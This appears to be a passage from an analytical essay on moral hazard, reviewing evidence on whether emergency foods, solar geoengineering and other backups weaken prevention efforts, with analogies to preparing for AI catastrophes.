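Denkenberger and Pearce's 2016 model had no term for moral hazard, but both models in the 2022 article include one. The model that uses Denkenberger's inputs and a survey of researchers assumes that moral hazard cancels an average of 4% of the benefit in a full-scale nuclear war, with a range of roughly 1 to 10%. Denkenberger and colleagues chose a figure above 1% because their calculation might be wrong. The model based on Anders Sandberg's inputs uses an average of 0.4%, on the grounds that the Soviet Union was also cutting its arsenal because it was running out of money.

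Denkenberger and colleagues expect about $100 million of planning and research to prevent 20 to 30% of the long-term harm from such a war. For a plan that cuts deaths by that much, the corrected elasticity gives a loss of about 4% if leaders judge the plan correctly. The mistake happens to fall within the survey model's margin for error. Sandberg's figure would be about ten times too low if nuclear winter research caused the whole 20% cut.

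Neither figure matters much to the article's conclusions. Its models suggest that the next dollar spent on the foods would do 100 to 400 times as much for humanity's long-term future as one spent on AI safety research. Reducing the benefit by another 10% would barely change that estimate.

Other inputs are far less certain than moral hazard. The survey went to 32 researchers, and eight replied, including two of the authors. The eight respondents' average guess was that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42% of humanity's long-term potential, while Sandberg's average was 7%. The comparison with AI safety also assumed that the field already had $3 billion to spend. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that the uncertainties outside the models are very large.

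### An objection to calculating at all

Denkenberger quoted the estimate in a forum reply to Sarah Weiler's *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022). She argued that people should concentrate on preventing any use of nuclear weapons instead of preventing or preparing for the worst wars. In her view, even one explosion could lead to escalation or weaken the taboo against using the weapons, and nobody can predict the consequences well enough to prepare for them. Weiler also feared that preparing for a nuclear winter would make escalation seem "not quite as scary and unthinkable anymore".

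Weiler rejected the estimate, arguing that there is no good reason to credit research on nuclear winter with the 20% cut in arsenals, and no way to know what would have happened if governments had been preparing emergency food in the 1980s. Weiler also argued that we can't simply assume fear of famine plays no part in a crisis, and concluded that trying to calculate the loss was neither feasible nor useful.

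There is good reason to doubt the 20% estimate. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986, some three years after scientists published the nuclear winter theory, and Gorbachev had economic and diplomatic reasons to want fewer weapons. For the 20%, the article cites a paper on Chinese nuclear forces, an odd source for cuts made by the superpowers. If other causes explain most of the cut, fear of famine did little to restrain arsenals, and a food plan has less restraint to undo. However, the estimate would be too low if arsenals would otherwise have grown, or if the fear mainly made leaders more cautious in crises.

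Weiler is less convincing on whether to estimate the effect at all. The elasticity is a poor prediction, but the calculation shows what would have to be true for preparing to do net harm, such as leaders badly overrating an untested plan. Weiler could not imagine any evidence that would remove the worry, and acknowledged having disliked the focus on worst cases before working out the arguments against it. Someone who refuses to estimate the effect still has to decide whether to fund the foods, and that decision depends on how large the effect is.

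The two sides disagreed less about the foods. Weiler accepted that food resilience looked achievable in the United States and that ALLFED's stark cost-effectiveness results counted in its favour. But Weiler still put prevention first, because food shortages are only one of the problems a nuclear war would cause.

Weiler also worried about money, since the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risks, was leaving the field. Governments could easily afford both preparation and prevention. The $100 million or so that Denkenberger and colleagues propose is about a twentieth of what one American agency planned to spend in 2021 on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The competition for private donors' money is more serious.

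### One set of foods for many disasters

Denkenberger replied that resilient foods would also help after a very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. Nobody can prevent an eruption, so preparing for one cannot weaken efforts to prevent it. Denkenberger and Pearce also considered smaller shocks. They put the chance of a 10% fall in world harvests at 0.3 to 3% a year and estimated that such a fall would kill about 500 million people on average. They cite about a 1% annual chance of extreme weather causing one, compared with about 0.2% for an accidental full-scale nuclear war and 0.1% for an eruption like Tambora's in 1815, which caused famines the following year. On these figures, people are more likely to need the foods because of bad weather than a war.

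In the 2022 models, the average loss from moral hazard is smaller for these 10% shortfalls, at 2% and 0.04%, because many of the causes are unrelated to nuclear weapons. Some loss remains because a regional nuclear war could also cause such a shortfall, and governments that felt safe from bad harvests might do less about climate change.

Denkenberger compared the foods to seat belts. Some evidence suggests that people drive less carefully when they wear one, but they are still safer overall. People outside the car, however, face the less careful driving without the protection of a belt. Countries that might be attacked are in a similar position if a food plan leads to larger arsenals.

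Weiler conceded that the worry shrinks when people present this work as a way to make the world more resilient in general, because it then sounds less like a promise that nuclear war would be bearable. Weiler remained torn, partly because people with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons could misuse talk of preparedness. A broader label would make the preparations look less alarming, but military planners would still know that the country could feed itself after a war. The stronger reason to prepare for many hazards is that the foods would save lives in disasters that no arms treaty could prevent. They would not work equally well in every disaster, however. Foods that depend on factories would be less useful if a government had cut off electricity to stop an AI system.

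## Solar geoengineering and public support for cutting emissions

Researchers have tested whether the prospect of solar geoengineering weakens public support for cutting emissions, using surveys, experiments with real money and advertisements shown to hundreds of thousands of people. This is more direct evidence than the figure for emergency food, which came from a calculation. The most discussed method would release sulphur dioxide or particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight, copying the cooling that follows a large volcanic eruption. The greenhouse gases would stay in the air and keep doing other damage, such as making the oceans more acidic. Cutting emissions is therefore the prevention here, and geoengineering limits the harm, as a shelter does.

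Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) recount in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts* that David Keith, a climate and energy researcher, applied the term "moral hazard" to geoengineering in 2000. The legal scholar Albert Lin later spelled out the insurance analogy, with the government as the insurer, geoengineering research as the policy and the public as the insured. By 2020 a review had listed 33 papers on the moral hazard objection, most of which contained arguments but no measurements.

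Geoengineering suits experiments because few people have heard of it. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, asked Americans whether some experts saw releasing sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere as a promising response to global warming. About 20% said yes, compared with about 70% among people who had just read a short explanation. One page of text can therefore create a difference in knowledge between two randomly assigned groups, which researchers could not have done with fallout shelters in 1961.

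### Offsets and a carbon tax

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, ran the first experiment on this question in which people's choices had real consequences. They gave 658 Germans €10 each after a reading task. Participants could keep the money as credit or spend some of it on carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere, at €1 for every 50 kg of carbon dioxide. Everyone read about climate change. One group also read about the risks and benefits of releasing particles into the upper atmosphere, and another read an equally long extra text about climate change, to separate the effect of learning about geoengineering from the effect of reading more.

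People who had read about geoengineering bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.22 for those who read the longer climate text and 4.00 for those who read the short one. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance. But after Merk and colleagues adjusted for other influences, such as how strongly people felt obliged to help, the gap between the geoengineering group and the short-text group was about 0.8 offsets and statistically significant.

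Cherry and colleagues found something similar when they asked 1,571 Americans in June 2020 how they would vote in a hypothetical vote on a national carbon tax of $15 a ton. The tax would cost the average person about $10 a month and pay for clean energy and local projects. Half of the participants first read a short illustrated summary of solar geoengineering. Support was 68.7% among those who read it and 65.5% among the rest, a difference that again could be chance (p = 0.17). After adjustment, the difference was 3.5 points and statistically significant (p = 0.04).

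Both results depend on adjustments that Antoan and colleagues object to. The two teams adjusted for answers that people gave after reading the text, including how effective they thought the offsets or the tax would be. If the text changed those answers, adjusting for them undoes part of the random assignment and can bias the comparison. Merk and colleagues also dropped 210 people who had answered "don't know" to one of the main questions. The unadjusted figures are safer. They show a small increase in support that may not be real, and they are decent evidence against a large fall. For Cherry and colleagues' vote, they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 8.

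If the increase is real, the reasons for it are relevant to shelters. After reading about geoengineering, 42% of Merk and colleagues' participants said they were more alarmed about climate change and only 3% said they were less so. But people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets, so alarm cannot fully explain the increase. The researchers think many people wanted to prevent a future in which somebody would have to use the technology. The increase was clearest among people who were unsure whether geoengineering would work or thought it mostly would not. People who thought it would work did not buy fewer offsets, although the worry about moral hazard applies most directly to them.

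Some people may support emissions cuts to avoid spraying acid-forming particles into the sky, which is an alarming idea. A food reserve is not frightening in this way, and nobody would demand stricter rules for AI companies to avoid one. Food reserves and shelters could therefore strengthen prevention only by signalling that the danger is serious.

### Ruling out an effect

Most later experiments found no significant effect, but a non-significant result may not rule out a large one. Suppose 100 people read about geoengineering, 100 do not, and 15 people in each group donate to a climate charity. The measured difference is zero, but with so few people the true effect could still be about 10 percentage points in either direction. A drop of that size would eliminate two-thirds of the donations.

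An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is too small to matter. The researchers choose a limit below which they would consider an effect unimportant. They then test whether the data rule out an increase larger than the limit and, separately, a decrease larger than the limit. If the data rule out both, the researchers have positive evidence that any effect is smaller than the limit. The larger the limit, the less reassuring this result is.

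Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, used equivalence tests in an experiment with 2,284 Americans. To hide their interest in climate change, they advertised it as a study of current topics and had every participant read a text on abortion, a text on gene editing, and a third text on solar geoengineering, cutting emissions or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to a climate charity or one of two other charities. They could also click on links to real petitions, one of which was about climate change. Finally, they gave their views on a carbon tax and said whether they meant to reduce their own emissions.

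| Measure | After the racism text | After the emissions text | After the geoengineering text | Size of effect ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 5 points |
| Average climate donation | 3.2p | 3.3p | 3.4p | 1.3p |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 6 points |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 | 0.21 |
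| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 0.20 |

None of the differences between the geoengineering and racism texts was significant, and Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that any moral hazard is negligible. The last column is less reassuring. Only about 15% of people donated to the climate charity, so a fall of 5 points would mean losing a third of the donors. The regression results behind the table give a somewhat narrower range, from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4, but a 3-point fall would still mean losing a fifth of the donors. The experiment rules out a collapse in support but not a loss that campaigners would notice. When Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tried the strictest of their three limits, none of the five measures passed.

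Support for the carbon tax also leaned slightly downwards after the geoengineering text, whereas Cherry and colleagues found that it leaned upwards. Neither unadjusted result is strong enough to contradict the other.

### The choice of comparison

In one comparison in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment, people who read about geoengineering were less inclined to cut their own emissions than people who read about cutting emissions (3.25 against 3.45). The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they do not count it as moral hazard, because people who read about geoengineering were no less inclined than people who read about racism. That is fair if the question is whether learning about geoengineering does harm by itself. But the emissions text seems to have encouraged people a little, unlike the geoengineering text. Newspapers and politicians have limited space, so a story about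 geoengineering may replace one about emissions.

The same pattern appeared in the largest experiment. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner paid to show about 340,000 Facebook users advertisements from a large American environmental organisation. They counted how many people "liked" the organisation's page, which their friends could see, or signed up for its newsletter, which was private and took more effort.

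The first round, in June 2018, reached about 172,000 users. Some advertisements asked whether solar geoengineering could help address climate change and invited people to support "rational" or "sensible" policy. Others called it a "techno-fix". Each was paired with an advertisement that made the same appeal without mentioning geoengineering. Among users interested in environmental topics, none of the geoengineering advertisements got significantly more or fewer likes than the one it was paired with.

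In the 2019 newsletter campaign, about 91,000 people saw an advertisement about either cutting emissions, geoengineering, or carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after the emissions advertisement and between 0.89% and 1.32% after the others, which is roughly 35 to 55% lower. Moderates also signed up less after the other advertisements, while conservatives' sign-up rates did not differ significantly. Merk and Wagner write that the geoengineering and carbon removal advertisements crowded out engagement, which seems inconsistent with the title of their article.

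Their overall conclusion can still be defended. When they ran the same messages as a campaign for likes, the results were mixed, and moderates responded better to one geoengineering message than to the emissions message. Some of the newsletter advertisements also asked people to support the organisation's work on "exploring solar geoengineering", which an environmentalist might refuse without caring any less about emissions. Others told people not to be distracted by geoengineering, but discussed it for several sentences before asking for help. These results show that geoengineering is a poor recruiting message, but sign-ups don't measure whether anyone who saw the advertisements became less willing to cut emissions.

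If an organisation replaced appeals for AI regulation with appeals for food reserves in its speeches and campaigns, regulation could lose supporters even if the reserves reassured nobody.

In April 2024, Antoan and colleagues divided 2,509 Americans into four groups. All four first read a short explanation of global warming. One group then read about solar geoengineering, one about the need to cut emissions, one about both, and one about neither. The researchers then averaged each person's support for eight policies, including a carbon tax, stricter fuel standards and subsidies for renewable energy.

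No text significantly changed average support. The largest estimate was an increase of 0.05 standard deviations among people who read both texts. Even the text arguing for cutting emissions had no significant effect. A single page may therefore be too weak to change people's views on climate policy in either direction, and the experiment might have missed a crowding-out effect that longer exposure would produce.

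The geoengineering text made readers less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts, by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made them more likely to agree that, without cuts, the world might have to use unproven technologies with harmful consequences, by 0.20 standard deviations. Both changes are the opposite of complacency, but they did not lead to more support for policy. Similarly, people who wrote simulations of distant dangers felt closer to those dangers but did not consistently support policies against them.

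Two experiments from 2026 suggest that climate interventions could encourage efforts to cut emissions. In *Removing carbon, governing deployment*, Scott-Buechler (2026) surveyed 1,488 American adults about laws to support carbon removal. Respondents tended to expect such laws to increase the use of renewable energy, though their predictions may be wrong. In *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) report that geoengineering generally increased cooperation on emissions in a group game where participants played the role of countries.

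### When support did fall

Descriptions that oversell geoengineering can reduce support for cutting emissions. *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which Americans read different descriptions of it. As the cost model predicts, support fell when the text presented geoengineering as a major solution that would leave little else to do. A more moderate version had no such effect. An honest account of a food reserve would resemble the moderate version, but a minister announcing the reserve would be tempted to oversell it.

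The best-known finding of crowding out comes from studies of carbon removal. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal*, gave 984 American adults information about different ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Some descriptions made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened were less supportive of policies to cut emissions.

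EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, announced that the researchers had asked whether carbon removal could put efforts to cut emissions at risk and found that the answer was "yes", but the study supports a weaker claim. It found an indirect effect, in which the text changed how threatened people felt by climate change, and that feeling was linked to support for policy. The researchers randomised only the text. People who feel less threatened by climate change differ from others in many ways, such as politics, so the link between feeling and support may overstate how much support would change if a text changed someone's feelings.

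CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support* describes two later experiments by the same team. Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues wanted to know whether earlier studies had reached conflicting results because they described the technology differently. They varied whether people also read about the effects of climate change, such as heat waves and flooding, and found no loss of support for climate policy. This weakens the 2017 result considerably, but carbon removal is still a useful case because, like a grain store, it doesn't frighten people as solar geoengineering does.

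In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024), 2,000 American voters saw statements about geoengineering from sources with different party ties. Some statements called it a complement to cutting emissions, some called it a substitute, and some warned of moral hazard. Whether the source belonged to the voter's own side strongly influenced trust and support for geoengineering, while the wording had little influence by comparison.

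Merk and Wagner also got a reaction from extreme wording. They tested two Facebook advertisements that used a picture of "madmen" and attacked the oil industry for making excuses. Among people interested in the environment, the version that called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse" got 0.74 points fewer likes from liberals and 0.61 points more from conservatives than the version that did not mention it. Merk and Wagner's explanation was that the plain attack on the oil industry had pleased liberals and annoyed conservatives, and that mentioning geoengineering weakened the attack. The lower number of likes from liberals is therefore weak evidence that geoengineering made them complacent.

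Evidence on how political groups respond is inconsistent. Cherry and colleagues found that support for the carbon tax rose by about 6 points among people with egalitarian or communitarian views and did not change among people with hierarchical or individualist views. Antoan and colleagues found hints of the reverse, with support rising among people who had been least concerned about global warming and, if anything, falling among liberals. Neither pattern is reliable, because the group differences in Antoan and colleagues' study just missed significance, and Cherry and colleagues measured worldviews after people had read the text.

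An earlier experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues had raised hopes that geoengineering could make conservatives more willing to accept climate science. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization*, argued that participants in that experiment had read an unrealistic text. Raimi and colleagues later found that reading about geoengineering did not reduce conservatives' scepticism. This research gives little reason to expect that AI shelters will win over people who dismiss the danger.

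### Years of exposure, and people with power

All these experiments measured reactions within minutes of reading a short text or seeing an advertisement. A national programme would be in the news for years, and people might get used to it. They might also forget the risks and remember only that somebody was dealing with the problem. *Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods* (Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues, 2025), a rare study of longer exposure, followed people through a six-week online course on carbon removal. They came out more accepting of the methods and also more critical of them. But 366 people answered the first survey, and the researchers could match only 29 of them to answers at the end. Those who enrolled already cared about climate solutions, and those who finished probably cared most, so the study shows little more than that longer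 exposure can have both effects.

Antoan and colleagues' article concluded that concerns about moral hazard should not discourage research as long as the public hears realistic messages. Olaf Corry, replying in an online discussion group on geoengineering, called this a huge leap because elites would have far more say over geoengineering than the public. He pointed out that most Americans already wanted faster action on climate change and had not got it. Douglas MacMartin, a geoengineering researcher who disagreed with Corry on other points, accepted this one and gave the example of gun control, which has very high support in surveys but which governments do not adopt. MacMartin still doubted that people would treat geoengineering as a reason to stop cutting emissions, any more than they run red lights because their cars have airbags.

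Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo reply that politicians respond to voters to some extent, so voters who stay concerned will restrain leaders who might do less. This is partly true, but concerned voters may never notice a minister quietly weakening a rule. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* accepts that geoengineering could undermine emissions cuts because powerful actors could use it as an excuse to go slowly.

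People should also find protection more reassuring once it exists and works. Participants in these experiments read about an untested idea with serious risks, and few would have thought the climate problem solved. A system that had visibly cooled the planet for ten years would be much more reassuring, and Antoan and colleagues concede that an actual programme could have entirely different effects. Similarly, a full warehouse of food should make people more complacent than a plan for a food reserve would, and experiments with texts about plans cannot show how people would react to a full warehouse.

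### An experiment on AI shelters

A comparable experiment on AI would need the three features that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo say no earlier geoengineering study had combined. It would hide its purpose among other topics. It would include a group that read about the dangers of AI but not about shelters, to separate the effect of the shelters from that of the danger. And it would measure actions, such as donating to an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation or writing to a member of parliament. A group like Antoan and colleagues' fourth, which read both texts, would also be worth including, to test whether presenting a shelter alongside regulation avoids any loss of support.

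An experiment on AI preparation would also have to measure beliefs that the climate studies mostly left out. Preparation could make people complacent and also signal danger, and if these effects canceled each other out, an experiment that recorded only donations would miss both. Researchers could ask participants how bad they expect a catastrophe to be, how likely they think it is, whether they believe regulation would work, and what they think AI researchers privately expect. The experiment could also vary who gets a place in the shelter.

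The cost model gives a way to justify the equivalence limit. If a shelter halves the loss, expected harm does not rise as long as prevention falls by no more than about 30%. If it cuts the loss by 10%, the limit is about 5%. Suppose that 15% of people normally click on a petition for AI regulation, and that clicks fall in proportion to real prevention, which is a generous assumption. For a 90% chance of ruling out a 30% fall when the shelter has no effect, an experiment needs about 1,100 people in each group, and for a 5% fall it needs about 39,000.

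The less protection a shelter gives, the harder it is to show that it does no net harm. An experiment the size of Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's would be almost large enough to test this for a very good national food reserve. Testing a bunker for a few hundred people, which would barely reduce the total loss, would take a larger study than any yet run on geoengineering. Merk and Wagner reached their sample size by buying advertisements, but that works only for the general public. There are far fewer officials and executives who decide how carefully companies test AI systems, so an experiment on them could detect only a large effect.

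## Solar geoengineering and what governments and companies do

Most people in those experiments answered alone, and few had any say over climate policy. Governments consider what other governments do when they set emissions targets, and companies lobby over the rules. A cheap technology that one country could use to cool the whole planet might change how all of them act. Economists have studied this with mathematical models and with group games played for money, and governments have known about the idea long enough that there is some history to examine.

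### A risky way out

Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, put 104 people into groups of four. Each group began with 200 tokens, which were later exchanged for money. In some rounds the members had 50 each, and in others two members had two or three times as many as the other two. A simulated disaster threatened to wipe out their remaining tokens. Every token a member paid into a common fund protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so a group that paid in 100 was fully protected. As with cutting emissions, each member alone bore the cost of a contribution that benefited the whole group.

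Forty-eight of the players had a further option. If their group fell short of 100, any one member could deploy, for free, a technology that represented geoengineering. All four members kept their remaining tokens if it worked and lost everything if it failed. Players knew the chance of success before they contributed anything.

| Chance that the technology works | Average paid in (100 needed) | Groups that reached 100 | Members who deployed it when their group fell short |
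|---|---|---|---|
| No technology | 77.9 | 7.7% | |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% | 80% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% | 7% |

The average payment rose from 77.9 to 86.5 when the technology was available, and the share of groups that reached safety nearly quadrupled. The increase in payments came mainly from the richer members. Payments fell only with the 90% technology, and that drop was not statistically significant. Cherry and colleagues had calculated, however, that self-interested players who were indifferent to risk would never pay in more because the technology existed, and would often pay in nothing.

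Cherry and colleagues suspect that players paid more because they feared a reckless member, and they had reason to. A group that had paid in 90 tokens was sure of keeping 90% of what it had left, so a 50% gamble was a terrible bet, yet 15% of members in groups that fell short of 100 tokens took it. If four people each gamble with that probability, there is almost an even chance that at least one will. Once a group reached 100 tokens, no member could gamble.

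Players with the 90% technology had little to fear, and paying less made them richer. Full protection cost 100 tokens, so a group relying on its fund could finish with at most 100 of its original 200. Groups that paid in about 65 tokens and then deployed the technology finished with roughly 120 on average, but they accepted a one-in-ten chance of losing everything instead of a predictable partial loss.

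*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier game by the same team, in which the technology always worked. Players were in groups of three whose members wanted different amounts of cooling, and the highest amount that anyone chose applied to all of them. They put an average of 41.0 of their 100 units into prevention when they could use the technology and 32.6 when they could not. Fear of one member's choice could again explain this difference. The groups still cooled about 25% more than was best for them overall, usually because of the member who wanted the most. The team generally found the same pattern in its 2026 experiment, which varied how well the technology worked and how certain its effects were.

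A food reserve should not produce this effect because it frightens nobody, but an emergency shutdown of AI systems might. If a government cut off networks or data centres that other countries depended on, it would harm all of them, and that prospect could push those countries to regulate AI well enough that nobody felt the need for a shutdown. Food and power reserves would make a shutdown less frightening, which is one of their main purposes. In the game, this would correspond to moving towards the 90% row, where the extra effort disappeared.

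### Who expected whom to relax

Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline gave one player in each group the role of policymaker in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). Their book *Climate Games* (2024) explains the rules. Four "citizens" had 100 tokens each, worth a dollar, and would lose them all in a disaster unless together they paid 160 into a fund. The policymaker had 60 tokens at stake but could not pay into the fund. The policymaker's main decision was whether to use geoengineering, which was free. If it worked, it prevented the disaster by itself, and if it failed, nothing changed. The policymaker knew the chance of success, which ranged from 10% to 90%, but the citizens learned only whether the policymaker had used it.

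The citizens paid in about the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. In a second experiment, some citizens knew nothing about the technology's chances of success and could imagine it was certain to work, yet they paid in as much as the others. A comparison group that never heard of geoengineering paid in only slightly more.

But many policymakers behaved as if citizens would relax. The share who used the technology fell from 99% at the best odds to 39% at the worst. The technology could do no direct harm, so the main strategic reason not to use it was the fear that citizens would hear about it and pay less.

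The article's title is easy to misread because Andrews and colleagues count geoengineering as a form of climate mitigation. The policymakers' fear reduced the use of geoengineering, while payments into the fund, which represent emissions cuts, did not fall. A mistaken belief that preparedness would weaken prevention therefore reduced preparedness without improving prevention.

The policymakers who held back the technology may have expected only a small drop in citizens' contributions. Suppose the group has an 80% chance of succeeding without the technology. Using one that works 10% of the time improves the odds only if the citizens' own chance of success stays above about 78%, so even a small expected drop justifies holding back. With a 50% technology, the citizens' chance could fall to 60% before using it became a mistake. With a 90% technology, using it would improve the odds even if citizens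 stopped paying altogether. Holding back the 10% technology also carried little risk, since it could raise the chance of disaster by at most 10 percentage points. Some policymakers may have thought a 10% chance was not worth the trouble.

If officials believe public warnings that shelters will make people complacent, they may drop a useful plan, even if the public would have kept demanding regulation. The loss would be largest if the plan was good, although policymakers in the game held back mostly when the technology was poor. Critics with evidence that officials or companies would relax should say so specifically, because a general warning about "people" may lead officials to blame voters.

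The game cannot show whether officials themselves would put less effort into prevention. Its policymakers were online volunteers playing for small sums, with no prevention budget to cut and no lobbyists to please. Unlike a minister who writes the rules for AI companies, they also had no power to weaken rules.

### When one country's threat moves the others

In economic models, governments have that power. *The Economics and Governance of Solar Geoengineering* (Moreno-Cruz, McEvoy and colleagues, 2025) reviews this literature and identifies conditions under which geoengineering would crowd out emissions cuts and others under which it would lead to larger cuts. The effect depends largely on how countries differ.

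Three of the review's four authors had worked out one such model in detail. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2023), in *International Climate Agreements under The Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, start with countries that share the benefits of every emissions cut but pay for their own. If n identical countries each look after themselves, together they cut 1/n of what would be best for all. Then each country gets the option of cooling the planet. The amount of cooling that country i wants is

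Gᵢ = γᵢ(Q° − Q)

where Q° is the best total of emissions cuts, Q is the actual total and γᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the country likes geoengineering.

Suppose the best total cut for ten countries is 100, so they cut only 10 in total when each acts alone. The shortfall is 90. A country with γ = 0.5 wants 45 units of cooling, and one with γ = 0.1 wants only 9. Cooling is cheap, so the country that wants the most can provide all 45 units by itself, and the others get that much whether they want it or not. Economists call this country the "free driver".

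Each extra unit of emissions cuts by any country reduces the cooling done by the country keenest on geoengineering by half a unit. A country that expects to suffer from too much cooling therefore has another reason to cut emissions, which McEvoy and colleagues call the "anti-driver" incentive. If the incentive is strong enough, more countries join a climate agreement and its members cut more than they would without geoengineering. If the excess cooling does little damage, total cuts can fall.

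Differences between countries also matter in other models. Moreno-Cruz (2015), in *Mitigation and the Geoengineering Threat*, found that once geoengineering is available, similar countries rely more on one another to cut emissions, while unequal ones may cut emissions by more than is efficient. Finus and Furini (2024), in *On the credibility of threats to avoid the deployment of solar geoengineering*, considered an agreement whose members threaten to start cooling if any country shirks. The threat can keep every country in the agreement, but only if the side effects of cooling are bad enough to deter shirking and mild enough for the threat to be credible.

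These results depend on countries fearing the technology. *Availability of risky geoengineering can make an ambitious climate mitigation agreement more likely*, which Gernot Wagner co-wrote, finds that the threat of geoengineering can help bring about such an agreement as long as countries see it as a credible but risky emergency response. Research that made geoengineering safe would weaken this effect by removing the reason to avoid it.

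Without the fear, the standard reasoning favors less prevention. Clark (2025) argues in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction* that common arguments for the technology, followed to their conclusion, imply that governments should use it to cut emissions more slowly. The cost model gave the same result for shelters. People who say that a backup will only supplement prevention are relying on something outside that calculation, such as a promise or a law.

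Shelters and food stores resemble Clark's case more than the free driver's. One country's grain does not harm its neighbours, so it gives them no anti-driver incentive. They might still worry that a country able to feed itself through a disaster would take bigger risks with AI. That worry could push them to seek an agreement, or equally to store their own grain and take the same risks.

### Britain after 2009, and iron in the ocean

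Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, looked for signs of crowding out in governments' actions. They chose Britain because its government had heard more about geoengineering than most. In 2009 the Royal Society, the country's national academy of sciences, published an influential report that recommended £100 million of geoengineering research. A parliamentary committee held an inquiry, and the government paid for three projects on solar geoengineering.

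The projects ended in 2014, and nothing replaced them. Between the report and 2021, British carbon emissions fell by over 30%. In 2019 Britain became the first major economy to set a legally binding target of net zero emissions, and in 2021 it committed to a 78% cut from 1990 levels by 2035. Conservative prime ministers led the country for most of that time, and Bodansky and Parker note that one might have expected such governments to prefer a technical fix.

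They acknowledge that nobody knows what Britain would have done without the report. It might have cut emissions further, or it might have done less, if learning about geoengineering made the problem seem more urgent. There is reason to think the report made little difference either way. The Climate Change Act of 2008 already required deep cuts by 2050, and much of the fall in emissions came from power stations giving up coal. Britain also never built a geoengineering system. Its history is evidence that a government can study a backup for five years without abandoning prevention, but it doesn't show how a government behaves once it has one.

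The other case is ocean iron fertilisation, a 1988 proposal to scatter iron in the sea so that algae would grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the depths when they died. Critics feared that field tests would lead to deployment and distract people from cutting emissions. More than a dozen tests followed, and they cast doubt on how much carbon the method would store and raised concerns about side effects. Lin (2013) cites one modelling estimate that fertilising the entire Southern Ocean would absorb at most 11% of humanity's 2004 emissions. Governments and funders turned to other methods. Fewer than 10% of experts who favour using several ways of removing carbon would now include this one.

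Bodansky and Parker conclude that testing ocean iron fertilization prevented complacency. Without tests at sea, they argue, extravagant claims about the method would have survived, and a frightened government might one day have acted on them. This argument is persuasive for methods that fail. But they accept that tests could show that solar geoengineering works, and that result would give governments a better reason than any report to relax their efforts to cut emissions.

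Testing is still the right policy for AI preparedness, because officials may otherwise trust a shelter that does not work. A country could test how long its hospitals run without outside power, or whether a factory can switch to making food from wood. Poor results would correct false confidence, and although good results might lead to less prevention, the protection would be real.

### Outdoor tests and start-ups

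Britain has moved towards outdoor experiments since 2021, when opposition from Indigenous and environmental groups led Harvard to postpone an experiment in Sweden that would have released tiny quantities of particles. In 2025 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced a programme of about £57 million that includes small outdoor experiments. *Governing SRM Research for Legitimacy and Justice* (Francis and Lenzi, 2026; SRM, or solar radiation management, is another name for solar geoengineering) describes the agency as actively pursuing outdoor work.

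Britain will not provide a clean test this time either. In October 2025 the Conservative Party, then in opposition, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act because of its cost. If Britain now weakens its climate targets, anyone who blames ARIA will first have to rule out energy bills and party politics as causes.

Private companies have moved with less oversight. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released sulphur compounds without authorisation in 2022. Andrews and colleagues write that the release was probably too small to affect the climate, but that the company was already selling "cooling credits" to pay for bigger ones. Mexico, where the company had launched balloons, responded by announcing a ban. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, by a former supporter of the research, reports that several start-ups now say they are developing the technology. SRM360 points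 out that nobody has yet deployed it on a large scale, and that doing so secretly would be impossible.

A start-up that sells cooling credits has an incentive to say that cooling works, and to say so to companies that would rather buy credits than cut emissions. Public agencies don't have that incentive. A private market in AI shelters would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because its customers include people who run AI companies.

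### Any backup as an excuse

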